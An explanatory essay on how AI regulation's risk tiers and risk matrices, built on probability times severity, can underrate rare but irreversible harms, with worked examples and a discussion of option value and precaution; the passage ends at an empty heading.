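# Risk tiers and rare permanent harms in AI regulation

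## What do risk tiers measure, and what does recoverability add?

A risk tier is a class to which a rule assigns an AI system or model, with more duties for higher classes. The best-known example, the European Union's 2024 AI Act, bans some uses, imposes requirements on a "high-risk" group and leaves most other systems alone. Laws for the most capable models, AI companies' own safety frameworks and government purchasing rules often use tiers too. Tiers are appealing because regulators have limited staff, and a program that sorts parcels needs less scrutiny than one used for sentencing defendants.

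Most of these schemes define risk as some combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. This definition leaves out whether the harm could be undone, so tiers based on it might overlook harms that are improbable but permanent. Several AI rules do mention reversibility, and whether they still overlook such harms depends on what effect the mention has.

### Hazard, harm and risk

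Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines harm more broadly in its *Risk Lexicon* (2021) to include mental, social and economic effects. AI rules need something like the broader definition, because a wrongful arrest or an unfair loan refusal may cause no physical injury. For example, face-matching software in a police station is a hazard because it can lead to the arrest of the wrong person, which is a harm.

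Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, whatever its probability. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a harm's probability depends on which event the assessor chooses. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in any single conversation, and holds ten million conversations a year. It is then almost certain to cause harm at least once that year. Both probabilities are correct, and a company that wants a low tier will prefer the one for a single conversation.

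The ISO/IEC guide defines risk as the combination of probability and severity, and the EU AI Act defines it in nearly the same words. "Combination" can be interpreted in more than one way. An assessor can calculate the expected harm by multiplying probability by severity for each possible harm and adding the results, or can take a severity-first approach, judging severity before considering probability. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards.

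The ISO/IEC guide splits probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Limiting harm is the closest of these to recovery, but the guide counts it towards probability, and no element covers what people can do once the harm is complete.

A definition of risk built on probability and severity can still account for permanence, because an assessor can count it under severity. OPSS notes that the EU's guidelines for its rapid-alert system on dangerous products used four severity categories, which depended partly on whether and how fully an injured person could recover. But severity also has to cover how painful a harm is, how many people it reaches and how much it costs, so a reader who sees only the final grade cannot tell how much permanence contributed, if at all.

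### When nobody can estimate the probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight limited "risk" to cases where people can measure the odds and called the other cases "uncertainty". An insurer with decades of fire records faces risk, while someone estimating how often a new kind of AI system will help build a biological weapon faces uncertainty, because there is no series of past cases to count.

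The probabilities of rare harms tend to be uncertain, and the estimate can then depend on the method chosen. If a system has run 1,000 times without causing a certain harm, an assessor who relies only on observed frequency puts the probability of that harm at zero. One who starts by treating every possible probability as equally plausible, and updates on the record, gets about 1 in 1,000. A cautious assessor who uses the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence range gets about 3 in 1,000. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company gains by collecting less data because a lack of observations is treated as a lack of risk.

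*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) goes further and argues that for some AI systems both the harms and their probabilities are unknown, so "risk" is the wrong word. That seems right for novel uses of the most capable models, but much less so for systems such as automated benefits decisions, where an agency can use its own appeals to count wrong refusals. Gasiola and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement. They recommend making estimates under several interpretations of probability, and they think assessors can at least rank harms by severity when they can't measure them in a unit such as money.

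Recoverability is useful here because people can often judge it without knowing how likely a harm is. For example, they can tell that a leaked medical file can't be made private again once strangers have read it, even if they don't know the probability of a leak.

### What it takes to undo a harm

Recoverability means how far, how fast and at what cost someone can restore the state that existed before a harm. The "someone" matters as much as the rest. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, work this out for AI agents, programs that act on files, databases and accounts with little supervision. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

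- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the person or program responsible already has the authority to put that state back, without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may satisfy only the first requirement. The requirements come from a small-scale setting but carry over fairly well to larger harms. For example, a hospital may have a perfect backup of its records and still be unable to recover the copies an intruder took.

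Even a successful restoration can erase later work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed another paragraph, and the researchers then restored the saved original. This erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the second writer's work, but when both edits touched the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged. The longer a mistake stands, the more people presumably build on it, which is one reason speed belongs in the definition of recoverability.

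Two other works on agents distinguish undoing an action from undoing its consequences. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents act with awareness of risk, has assessors consider whether the data can be restored and whether the real-world consequences can be reversed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences as well as by the command. For example, cancelling an action does not remove data that somebody has already copied.

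An irreversible harm is one after which no feasible means restores the earlier state. Because feasibility changes over time, a harm can be called irreversible only as of a given date. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers could delete a person's data from some simple machine-learning models, but that the same methods would not work on most of the deep-learning systems behind generative AI. In April 2026 a team led from the University of Maryland presented a technique that selectively erases information from a trained model (University of Maryland, *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory*). It relies on checkpoints, which are snapshots that developers save during training. A developer who kept none could not use the method, so recoverability depends partly on what people did before anything went wrong. No such technique can erase what a model has already revealed to its users.

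### Restoring, compensating and stopping

People use "remedy" for three quite different things, and AI offers everyday illustrations of each.

Suppose an automated system wrongly refuses someone a disability benefit, and the agency later reverses the decision and pays the arrears. This restores the claimant's position, at least if they managed without the money in the meantime. If they were evicted, the arrears do not get their flat back.

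If police detain a man for a week because face-matching software picked the wrong person, nobody can give him back the week, but a court can award him money as compensation.

When a bank discovers that its credit-scoring model rejects creditworthy applicants, it can switch the model off. Stopping the model protects future applicants but does not help those it has already rejected.

The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out separate duties to stop a wrongful act (Article 30), restore the earlier situation (Article 35) and compensate for damage (Article 36). A state must restore the earlier situation unless that is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of restoring instead of compensating. A state can therefore be excused from restoring even where restoration is possible.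 In AI rules, the distinction between stopping and restoring is probably easier to miss than the one between restoring and compensating. A power to shut a system down or withdraw it from sale is valuable, but it is no evidence that the harm already done is recoverable.

Compensation also separates irreversible harm from irremediable harm, which people can neither reverse nor adequately make good in another way. If a delivery robot crushes a bicycle beyond repair, the harm is irreversible but not irremediable, because an identical new bicycle leaves the owner no worse off. A death is both irreversible and irremediable. The week in a cell is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what "adequately" means. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the UN's principles for business, sets a demanding standard. It treats any limit on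 returning people to a situation the same as, or equivalent to, the one they had before as irremediability, and it counts money only so far as money achieves that return. By this standard, the new bicycle is an adequate remedy, but the court award is not, however generous.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) holds that irreversibility makes a harm ethically graver because it removes the possibility of repair or compensation. This is plausible for the worst harms, but as a general claim it conflates irreversibility with severity, as the bicycle example shows.

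Permanence is also distinct from severity. If a faulty fraud detector freezes 200,000 bank accounts for three days, people miss rent and cannot buy food. That harm is severe, but the bank can unfreeze the accounts and refund the charges, and most customers will recover within weeks. If a chatbot tells a stranger about one person's old medical appointment, most people would call the harm modest, but it is permanent. Waghmare and Sufi accordingly consider reversibility alongside severity rather than in place of it, noting that an action can do serious harm even when compensation is available.

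### Four ways a rule can treat recoverability

Suppose two AI systems are equally likely to cause harm, and the harms look equally severe except in permanence. The operator of one system can correct its errors within a week, but the other system's errors are permanent. A rule can treat the two systems in four ways.

Recoverability may be *absent* from the assessment. The assessor then considers only probability and a severity scale that excludes permanence, and so puts both systems in the same tier.

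Recoverability may be a *listed factor*, meaning that the rule names it among the things an assessor considers but gives it no fixed effect on the result. For example, the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from CISA, the US cyber agency, list recoverability among the attributes that analysts use to score an incident. According to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, the score is a weighted average of eight categories, from zero to 100. If recoverability carried a tenth of the weight (a made-up figure), moving from fully recoverable to wholly unrecoverable would add at most ten points, and low marks in other categories could cancel them. Many listed factors, unlike this one, have no assigned weight, so the assessor judges how much they count.

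Recoverability may be a *class boundary*, where the line between reversible and irreversible harm separates one level of a scale from the next. For example, a severity scale might put temporary injury at level two and permanent injury at level three. A system that could cause temporary injury and one that could cause permanent injury would then get different severity levels, but they may still end up in the same tier if the assessor combines severity with a very low probability.

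Recoverability may also be a separate test, which an assessor judges apart from probability and which can by itself change the class or the duty. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme for agents uses such a test. Its five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible", describe what follows if an action succeeds as requested, so the chance of a malfunction doesn't affect the class. Under their suggested policy, an agent may take a restorable action and report it afterwards, but may never take an irreversible one on its own authority.

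A separate test for recoverability can flag trivial actions. That scheme counts sending a message to an outsider as irreversible, however dull the message, and the draft registry puts 115 of 536 software tools in the irreversible class. The test therefore needs a measure of severity alongside it, so that a law does not treat every permanent effect as grave. Rating recoverability also takes judgement. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the registry. This is weak evidence about accuracy because the reviewer was not independent, but some of the differences depended on who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might already have seen the change.

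A rule can also use the word "irreversible" without the word affecting any outcome. Fry reports that the Australian government's 2024 proposal reserved "high risk" for AI systems whose effects were "systemic, irreversible and perpetual", and gave as examples medical devices, border control and systems that decide access to education or jobs. Yet a university can reopen a wrongly rejected application, at least for a while. If such systems count as high-risk anyway, the list of uses determines the tier and the word "irreversible" has no effect. One can test any scheme by holding probability and every other aspect of the harm fixed, changing only whether people can undo it, and checking whether the tier or the duty changes.

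## How can a probability-times-severity score hide a permanent harm?

Expected harm, the sum of probability times severity over the possible harms, has a short formula:

expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E, and s(E) is its severity. Anything about a harm that neither number reflects has no effect on the total.

Suppose two AI systems can each cause one kind of harm:

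| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm in a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss | €1 million | €10 billion |
| Can anyone repair it? | Yes | No |
| Expected harm per year | 0.1 × €1 million = €100,000 | 0.00001 × €10 billion = €100,000 |

A regulator that sorts systems by expected harm has to put A and B in the same tier. The calculation leaves out permanence, so B would score €100,000 even if its operator could make good the whole €10 billion loss. An assessor might count permanence under severity, for example by doubling B's loss to €20 billion, but a system with that same loss and half of B's probability would still score €100,000. Gasiola and colleagues call the low score for improbable but extreme harms the "blind spot" of expected risk.

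Kaplan and Garrick (1981) raised this objection in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, calling "probability times consequence" misleading and preferring "probability and consequence". In their method, the analyst lists scenarios and then draws a curve showing, for each level of damage, the chance of damage at least that large. A's curve stays at 1 in 10 up to €1 million and then drops to zero. B's stays at 1 in 100,000 up to €10 billion. The two curves have the same mean but very different shapes. The curves still leave out permanence unless the analyst gives lasting damage its own axis, which the method allows.

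### The same two systems on a risk matrix

Few assessors have figures this exact. Many use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood classes on one axis, severity classes on the other, and a score or colour in each cell. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists such matrices among the common techniques for combining ratings that are not measurements.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *General aviation policy framework appendix b* contains a typical five-by-five matrix, in which each score is a likelihood rank from 1 to 5 multiplied by an impact rank from 1 to 5. Suppose an assessor rates A as "likely" (4) with "low" impact (2), and B as "rare" (1) with "very high" impact (5). A scores 8 and B scores 5. Although their expected harms are equal, A would be a "high" risk and B only "moderate" under the grades in *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023) from RDaSH, an English health trust.

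Multiplying the ranks causes the drop. From A to B, severity rises 10,000-fold and its rank goes up by three, while probability falls 10,000-fold and its rank goes down by three. Adding the ranks would give both systems 6, which matches their equal expected harms. But when two ranks add up to six, their product shrinks as they move further apart, so 3 × 3 gives 9, 2 × 4 gives 8 and 1 × 5 gives 5.

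Practitioners disagree about whether to add or multiply the ranks. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, holds that both give the same practical order of priority, but A and B show that this is false. Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, criticise at least 18 US states for adding, because a frequent event with no consequences would still get a substantial score. Their criticism holds for scales that start at zero, but where each rank stands for a multiple of the rank below, adding comes closer to expected harm than multiplying does. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, rejects both operations because ranks only put things in order and nobody can say what a score of 6 means.

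Multiplying ranks also caps the score of a rare harm. In the aviation authority's table, a "rare" event scores at most 5, whether the loss is €10 billion or €10 trillion. Mamuji and Etkin found the same feature in a matrix used by Ohio's emergency planners. An event with "little to no probability" in the next century could rank no higher than 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, so an accident that destroyed the state would rank below coastal flooding.

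A score can include permanence and still give it little weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's formula, which multiplies frequency by the sum of duration and speed of onset, and by the sum of detectability and predictability.

 A permanent hazard gets a higher duration score than a transient one, but a low frequency shrinks that difference along with everything else.

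### Cox's critique and the replies

The best-known criticism of these grids is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. It showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent), because its cells are too coarse. If each probability class and each severity class covers a tenfold range, two hazards in the same cell can differ a hundredfold in expected harm.

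Cox also showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Krisper retells one of the examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first leak "medium" and the second "high", although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

Such reversals can make a matrix worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse harms tend to be rarer. In Cox's demonstration, frequency equals a constant minus severity, and a two-by-two grid rates a hazard "medium" if exactly one of the two is high. If the constant is 0.75 and the dividing line is 0.5, a hazard with frequency 0.35 and severity 0.4 has a product of 0.14 and rates "low", while one with frequency 0.05 and severity 0.7 rates "medium" even though its product is only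 0.035.

In both examples the matrix overrates the rarer, more severe hazard. The direction of the error depends on how the designer fills in the cells, so Cox's reversals don't prove that matrices neglect rare disasters.

A theorem in the same article bears more directly on system B. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, sets out the argument. It takes risk to be probability times severity, with both on scales from 0 to 1, and makes three demands of a grid coloured from green (lowest) to red (highest):

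- every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell;
- a rise in probability and severity together never leads straight from green to red without an intermediate colour;
- equal risks get equal colours, as far as a grid allows, at the green and red ends.

The whole lowest-probability row must therefore be green, however severe the harm. The row runs down to a probability of zero, so even its most severe cell contains risks with almost no expected harm. A grid that tracks expected harm as closely as possible then has to put B in the lowest class. However, the proof depends on the scales. If each class covers a tenfold range and the lowest one starts above zero, the risks in the bottom row's most severe cell are no longer negligible, and the row does not have to be all green.

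Many designers ignore these conditions. *Risk management*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, reports that most of the oil and gas papers examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition the warning requires. The "low" class held risks that differed a thousandfold, but the researchers found a reversed ranking only after they added four artificial data points. They concluded that the problem was real but of limited practical scope. They advise keeping matrices, provided the results inform decisions but do not determine them.

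Their figures also show how an expected-harm score can rank a rare, lasting disease far below a common, less severe one. HIV got the highest severity, 100,000, and a frequency of one in a million, for a product of 0.1. Epstein–Barr virus got a severity of 100 and a frequency of 0.9, for a product of 90. The severities were the researchers' own judgements, but they would have had to rate HIV as 900,000 times as severe as Epstein–Barr, instead of 1,000 times, for the two products to be equal.

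Talbot, who helped build a risk-assessment platform that includes a matrix, accepts Cox's points but replies that no tool compares all hazards correctly. Talbot sees a matrix as a way to sort a long list quickly, and thinks most of its flaws matter only when people rely on it alone. Talbot also expects clear definitions of each class to bring independent teams to similar ratings. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, give reason to doubt this, because assessors of leisure activities gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after lengthy reflection.

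The defence works best where a low rating only postpones attention. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool that helps decide which issues to treat first and which need no further consideration for now. Wrongly postponing an issue loses some time and money if the harm is repairable, but if the harm is permanent, there may be no later chance to correct the mistake.

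Assessors leave some harms off the grid. Talbot advises them to rate the worst *credible* outcome rather than the worst possible one. Mamuji and Etkin found similar wording in official guidance. A 2013 US guide told communities to consider only threats that could "plausibly occur", and Britain's risk register excluded "highly implausible scenarios". Under any of these instructions, an assessor could drop B before anyone asked whether its harm was permanent.

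Coarse likelihood classes can also raise a rare harm's ranking. In Kansas, the lowest class covered any chance up to 10 per cent a year, so A and B would both fall into it and B would rank higher because it is more severe. But B would also get the same score as an equally severe harm 10,000 times as likely.

### Many systems over many years

Tiers usually apply to one system at a time, but the public is exposed to all of them. Suppose operators run 2,000 systems like B for ten years, which makes 20,000 system-years. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

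1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 18%.

Two thousand systems like A and two thousand like B have the same total expected harm over the decade, €2 billion, but very different ranges of outcomes. The A systems would cause about 2,000 losses of €1 million each, and the total would almost certainly fall within €130 million of €2 billion. The B systems would most likely cause no loss, but if they did cause one, it would be at least €10 billion and irreversible.

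A matrix does not show this. An assessor who rates each of the 2,000 B systems separately will rate every one "moderate". Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard under which matrix ratings cannot be added together, so no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. To find the 18 per cent, a regulator has to go back to the probabilities and count the systems.

The assumption that AI systems fail independently is questionable, since many products can run on the same model and share its faults. In the extreme case, all 2,000 systems fail together or not at all. The chance of any failure over ten years then drops to about 1 in 10,000, but the loss rises to €20 trillion, so the expected harm is still €2 billion.

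### Losses that average out and losses that end the series

Suppose A's operator sets aside €100,000 a year. A causes a loss about once in ten years, and ten years of savings pay for it. The operator may need to borrow if a loss comes early, but the savings cover the losses in the long run. B's operator, saving at the same rate, would need 100,000 years to save the €10 billion needed to cover one loss. If the harm occurs in year 50, the fund holds €5 million, or one two-thousandth of the loss.

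Mamuji and Etkin compare two risks to a community. Under the first, it loses 1 per cent of its assets every year. Under the second, it has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing all of them. Multiplying probability by severity gives the same average yearly loss for both, but the community can live with the first risk indefinitely and may never recover if the second loss occurs. Mamuji and Etkin call treating the two as equal a "false equivalence".

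Suppose that some communities face only the first risk and others only the second. Assets in both groups grow by 2 per cent a year before losses, and a community that loses everything cannot rebuild. After 300 years, a community facing the first risk is about 19 times as rich as at the start. Across a large number of communities facing the second risk, average wealth is also about 19 times its starting level. But 95 per cent of these communities have nothing, and the average comes entirely from the few survivors, each about 380 times as rich as at the start.

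Insurance can sometimes average losses across many operators instead of over time. If 100,000 operators of systems like B each paid €100,000 a year, the pool would collect €10 billion annually, enough to cover the one loss expected among them each year. This works only if the pool is very large, failures don't happen together, and money can make up for the loss, which it can't when the harm is irremediable.

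Averaging fails because some losses are ruinous, meaning that whoever bears them cannot continue afterwards. A loss can be permanent without being ruinous. For example, a delivery company whose robots irreparably crush a few bicycles every year can budget for them as easily as for repairs. The argument therefore supports extra weight only for permanent losses that are large compared with the resources of whoever suffers them. A sum that would bankrupt a town might only strain a country's budget for a year. The value of waiting for more information is a separate argument, and it can apply to smaller losses too.

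### What a clean record can prove

So far we have treated B's probability as known. In practice someone has to estimate it, and a record without accidents provides little information about how likely rare events are.

The cautious assessor who got about 3 in 1,000 from 1,000 harmless runs was using the "rule of three", which is common in medicine. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that "zero events detected" does not prove a treatment harmless. Reviewers also need to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. The same questions apply to AI, where a harm may surface late or go unreported, and where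 an update can make the old record less informative about the current system.

Suppose systems like B have run for 10,000 system-years without a harm. That record is consistent with a yearly probability of up to about 3 in 10,000, thirty times B's figure. At that upper limit, the expected harm is €3 million a year instead of €100,000.

To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, operators would need 300,000 system-years without a harm, such as 2,000 systems running for 150 years. If B's true probability is 1 in 100,000, there is a 95 per cent chance that the harm would happen at least once in that time. A regulator can let repairable failures occur and count them, but doing the same for B would mean letting the disaster happen.

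The upper limit is not a best estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of some unobserved side effects. Assessors can also use other evidence, such as near misses or the failure rates of components. Kaplan and Garrick thought that a lack of data was exactly when probability, understood as a degree of belief, was needed. They also added an "other" category, with its own probability, to the list of scenarios to cover harms that nobody had thought of.

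Probability and severity are hard to estimate well for the most capable AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to expert judgement as a possible substitute for missing data on rare, severe harms, but says its proper use and limits remain underexplored. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot assign probabilities to many of the possible catastrophes because they have not even imagined them. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate their probabilities and costs. The resulting estimates would be more disciplined but still guesses.

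### Schemes that tolerate less as severity rises

Not every scheme that combines probability with severity has this problem. A and B tie because expected harm trades off probability and severity one for one, so a harm 10,000 times as severe is acceptable if it is 10,000 times less likely. A regulator can require the tolerated probability to fall faster than severity rises. Suppose it limits probability times the *square* of severity, and sets the limit so that A just passes. The tolerated probability for a €10 billion loss is then 1 in a billion a year, and B's probability is 10,000 times higher. Aviation's probability limits also fall as severity rises.

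A matrix can do something similar if its designer chooses the cells directly instead of multiplying ranks. In the military matrix that Krisper reproduces, a catastrophic hazard with "remote" frequency rates "high", while a marginal hazard that is "probable" rates "medium". The matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* gives 3 out of 5 to both a catastrophic consequence of very low likelihood and a "significant" consequence of high likelihood, whereas multiplying the ranks would have given 5 and 8 respectively.

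Such schemes avoid the tie and the lower matrix score, but they respond to the size of a harm rather than its permanence. If B's €10 billion loss were repairable, B would fail the squared test by just as much, unless the severity figure already reflected permanence. A ceiling for each system also doesn't limit the total risk, which grows with the number of systems. A stricter ceiling is harder to verify, too. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that a yearly probability is below 1 in a billion would take three billion system-years without a harm.

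## Does permanence deserve weight beyond its expected cost?

An assessor who left permanence out of a severity estimate can correct the estimate by including it. It is less obvious that permanence deserves extra weight after that. In the 1970s, economists working on forests and roads first gave a reason for the extra weight.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should develop a natural area if it cannot undo the development. One of their cases was a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to clear-cut logging. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the forest later, and only preserving it lets the authorities choose again in ten years. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should mark down the expected benefits of logging to reflect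 the loss of that choice.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its expected value will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner cares only about the average outcome.

A small example shows why. Suppose an operator is deciding whether to deploy a system. Deployment pays €10 million in the first year. In the second year it pays €20 million if the system is harmless (90 per cent likely) and loses €150 million if it is harmful (10 per cent). By the end of the first year the operator will know which it is, whether or not the system is running. In millions of euros, and ignoring interest:

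| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, irrevocably | 10 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 13 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 3 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, deploy only if harmless | 0.9 × 20 | 18 |
| Deploy now, withdraw after a year if harmful | 10 + 0.9 × 20 | 28 |

Irrevocable deployment has a positive expected value of 13, but that does not justify it, because waiting to learn is worth 18. A simple expected-value test would still approve it, because the test compares deploying only with never deploying, which is worth zero.

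Waiting is worth 18 with learning and 3 without it, so the learning is worth 15, which is the expected loss the operator avoids by finding out in time (0.1 × 150). Economists call this the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the option value used in investment theory, which is the net gain from keeping the choice open when one expects to learn. Here that gain is 18 − 13 = 5, because the operator gives up 10 of first-year income for learning worth 15.

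The figure of −150 already covers everything bad about the harm, including its permanence. The quasi-option value corrects a test that left out the possibility of deciding later, so adding it does not count the harm twice. An analyst who includes the later decision from the start gets 18 and 13 by ordinary expected-value arithmetic and needs no extra term.

The argument concerns irreversible decisions, which are not quite the same as irreparable harms. In the last row of the table, the harm may be as permanent as before, but the operator withdraws the system before it happens. A right to withdraw in the second year would be worth nothing if the harm occurred in the first. For an operator who would otherwise wait, a way to withdraw in time is worth up to €10 million, the difference between €28 million and €18 million.

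### When waiting is not worth it

Fisher later listed three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect of reducing that uncertainty with time, and at least one irreversible alternative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes the list in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). The second condition, the prospect of learning, is the easiest to forget. The OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis also treats the chance to gather new information as necessary.

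Partial learning may not be enough to justify waiting. Suppose a year of waiting exposes a harmful system only half the time and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 3 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5, less than the 13 the operator gets by deploying now. Waiting is better here only if the chance of detection exceeds two-thirds. If people can learn about the system only by running it, they learn nothing by waiting, though they might learn from a small trial that they can stop.

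Delay also causes permanent losses. The operator who waits never gets the first year's €10 million, and if that sum represented lives saved, nobody could bring back the people who died in the meantime. The table already includes this loss. If the first year had been worth more than €15 million, immediate deployment would have been the better choice even if it could not be reversed.

Precautions can be irreversible too. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, firms cannot recover most of what they invest, but they can often postpone the spending until they know more. This applies to a company buying pollution-control equipment. Sunstein reports that some economists have therefore argued that uncertainty and irreversibility favour spending *less* on cutting greenhouse gases for now. Sunstein compares the sunk costs with the permanent losses from climate change and thinks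 the losses outweigh them. The comparison is needed because option value does not automatically favour precaution.

The result also needs fewer qualifications for all-or-nothing choices than for choices of degree. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of its conclusions need changing when a society can partially develop an area. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

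### Is everything irreversible?

Sunstein's earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) turned option value into a rule for regulators, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm and lack information about its size and likelihood should pay for an "option" to prevent it later.

Sunstein argues that when environmentalists call a harm irreversible, they mean a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. He accepts the objection that every act is irreversible in a broader sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working this afternoon will never get the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but the loss is too small for anyone to propose special precautions against it.

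This reply works, but it makes irreversibility depend on severity, which raises a more serious objection. Sunstein observes that permanence often looks like "an aspect of seriousness". Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, and any reasonable measure of severity will reflect that difference. If severity already includes permanence, giving permanence a separate weight counts it twice.

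Suppose a chemical spill costs a fishing village €1 million a year. If future losses are discounted at 3 per cent a year, three years of damage cost about €2.8 million in today's money, and permanent damage costs about €33 million. The discounted total already makes the permanent spill nearly twelve times as severe, so an assessor who then doubles the €33 million "because the damage is permanent" counts the same years of damage twice.

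Sunstein thinks two concerns survive this objection. One is the flexibility that option value measures. The other is that some losses differ in kind from a loss of money. People do not regard a species of tiger as interchangeable with even a very large sum of money. They still accept trade-offs between unlike things all the time, so the tiger is not infinitely valuable, and Sunstein admits that the difference in kind implies no particular policy. It does seem to mean that assessors should record such a loss in its own terms rather than multiply a monetary figure by some factor.

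### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

The precautionary principle predates Sunstein's version and varies in strength. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Stronger versions, for which Sunstein (2003) gives the catchphrase "better safe than sorry", require proof of safety before anyone may act.

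Sunstein mainly objects to the strong versions of the precautionary principle because every option carries risks. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, which can also cause irreversible harm. A principle that forbids both gives the country no guidance. The Rio wording partly avoids this objection because it covers only measures that are worth their cost, but applying it requires some way to work out that cost.

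Sunstein also discusses a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle for the worst outcomes. In its purest form, it relies on "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin when three conditions, taken from John Rawls, are met: nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. In Gardiner's example, option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the odds.

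Economists often object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) rejects this objection because it relies on probabilities that, by assumption, nobody has. A better objection, which he also discusses, is that the rule is trivial when safety costs almost nothing and dangerous when it costs a lot. A society that spent heavily to remove every catastrophic hazard of unknown probability could have nothing left for very bad hazards with a 90 per cent chance of occurring.

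Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance of the odds is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a probability lies between, for example, 1 and 5 per cent. And if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having whatever the probabilities are.

Sunstein treats artificial intelligence as one of his harder cases and doubts that anyone has a basis for putting the chance of horrific harm from it within 50 years at 10 per cent rather than 60. He also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He advises comparing how much worse the worst case is with what society loses by avoiding it, which regulators can sometimes do roughly without probabilities. When waiting to learn more is imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable for AI, as he does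 for pandemics and climate change.

None of this gives permanence independent weight. Maximin ranks options by how bad their worst outcomes are, so permanence matters only to the extent that it makes those outcomes worse.

### Losses without a ceiling

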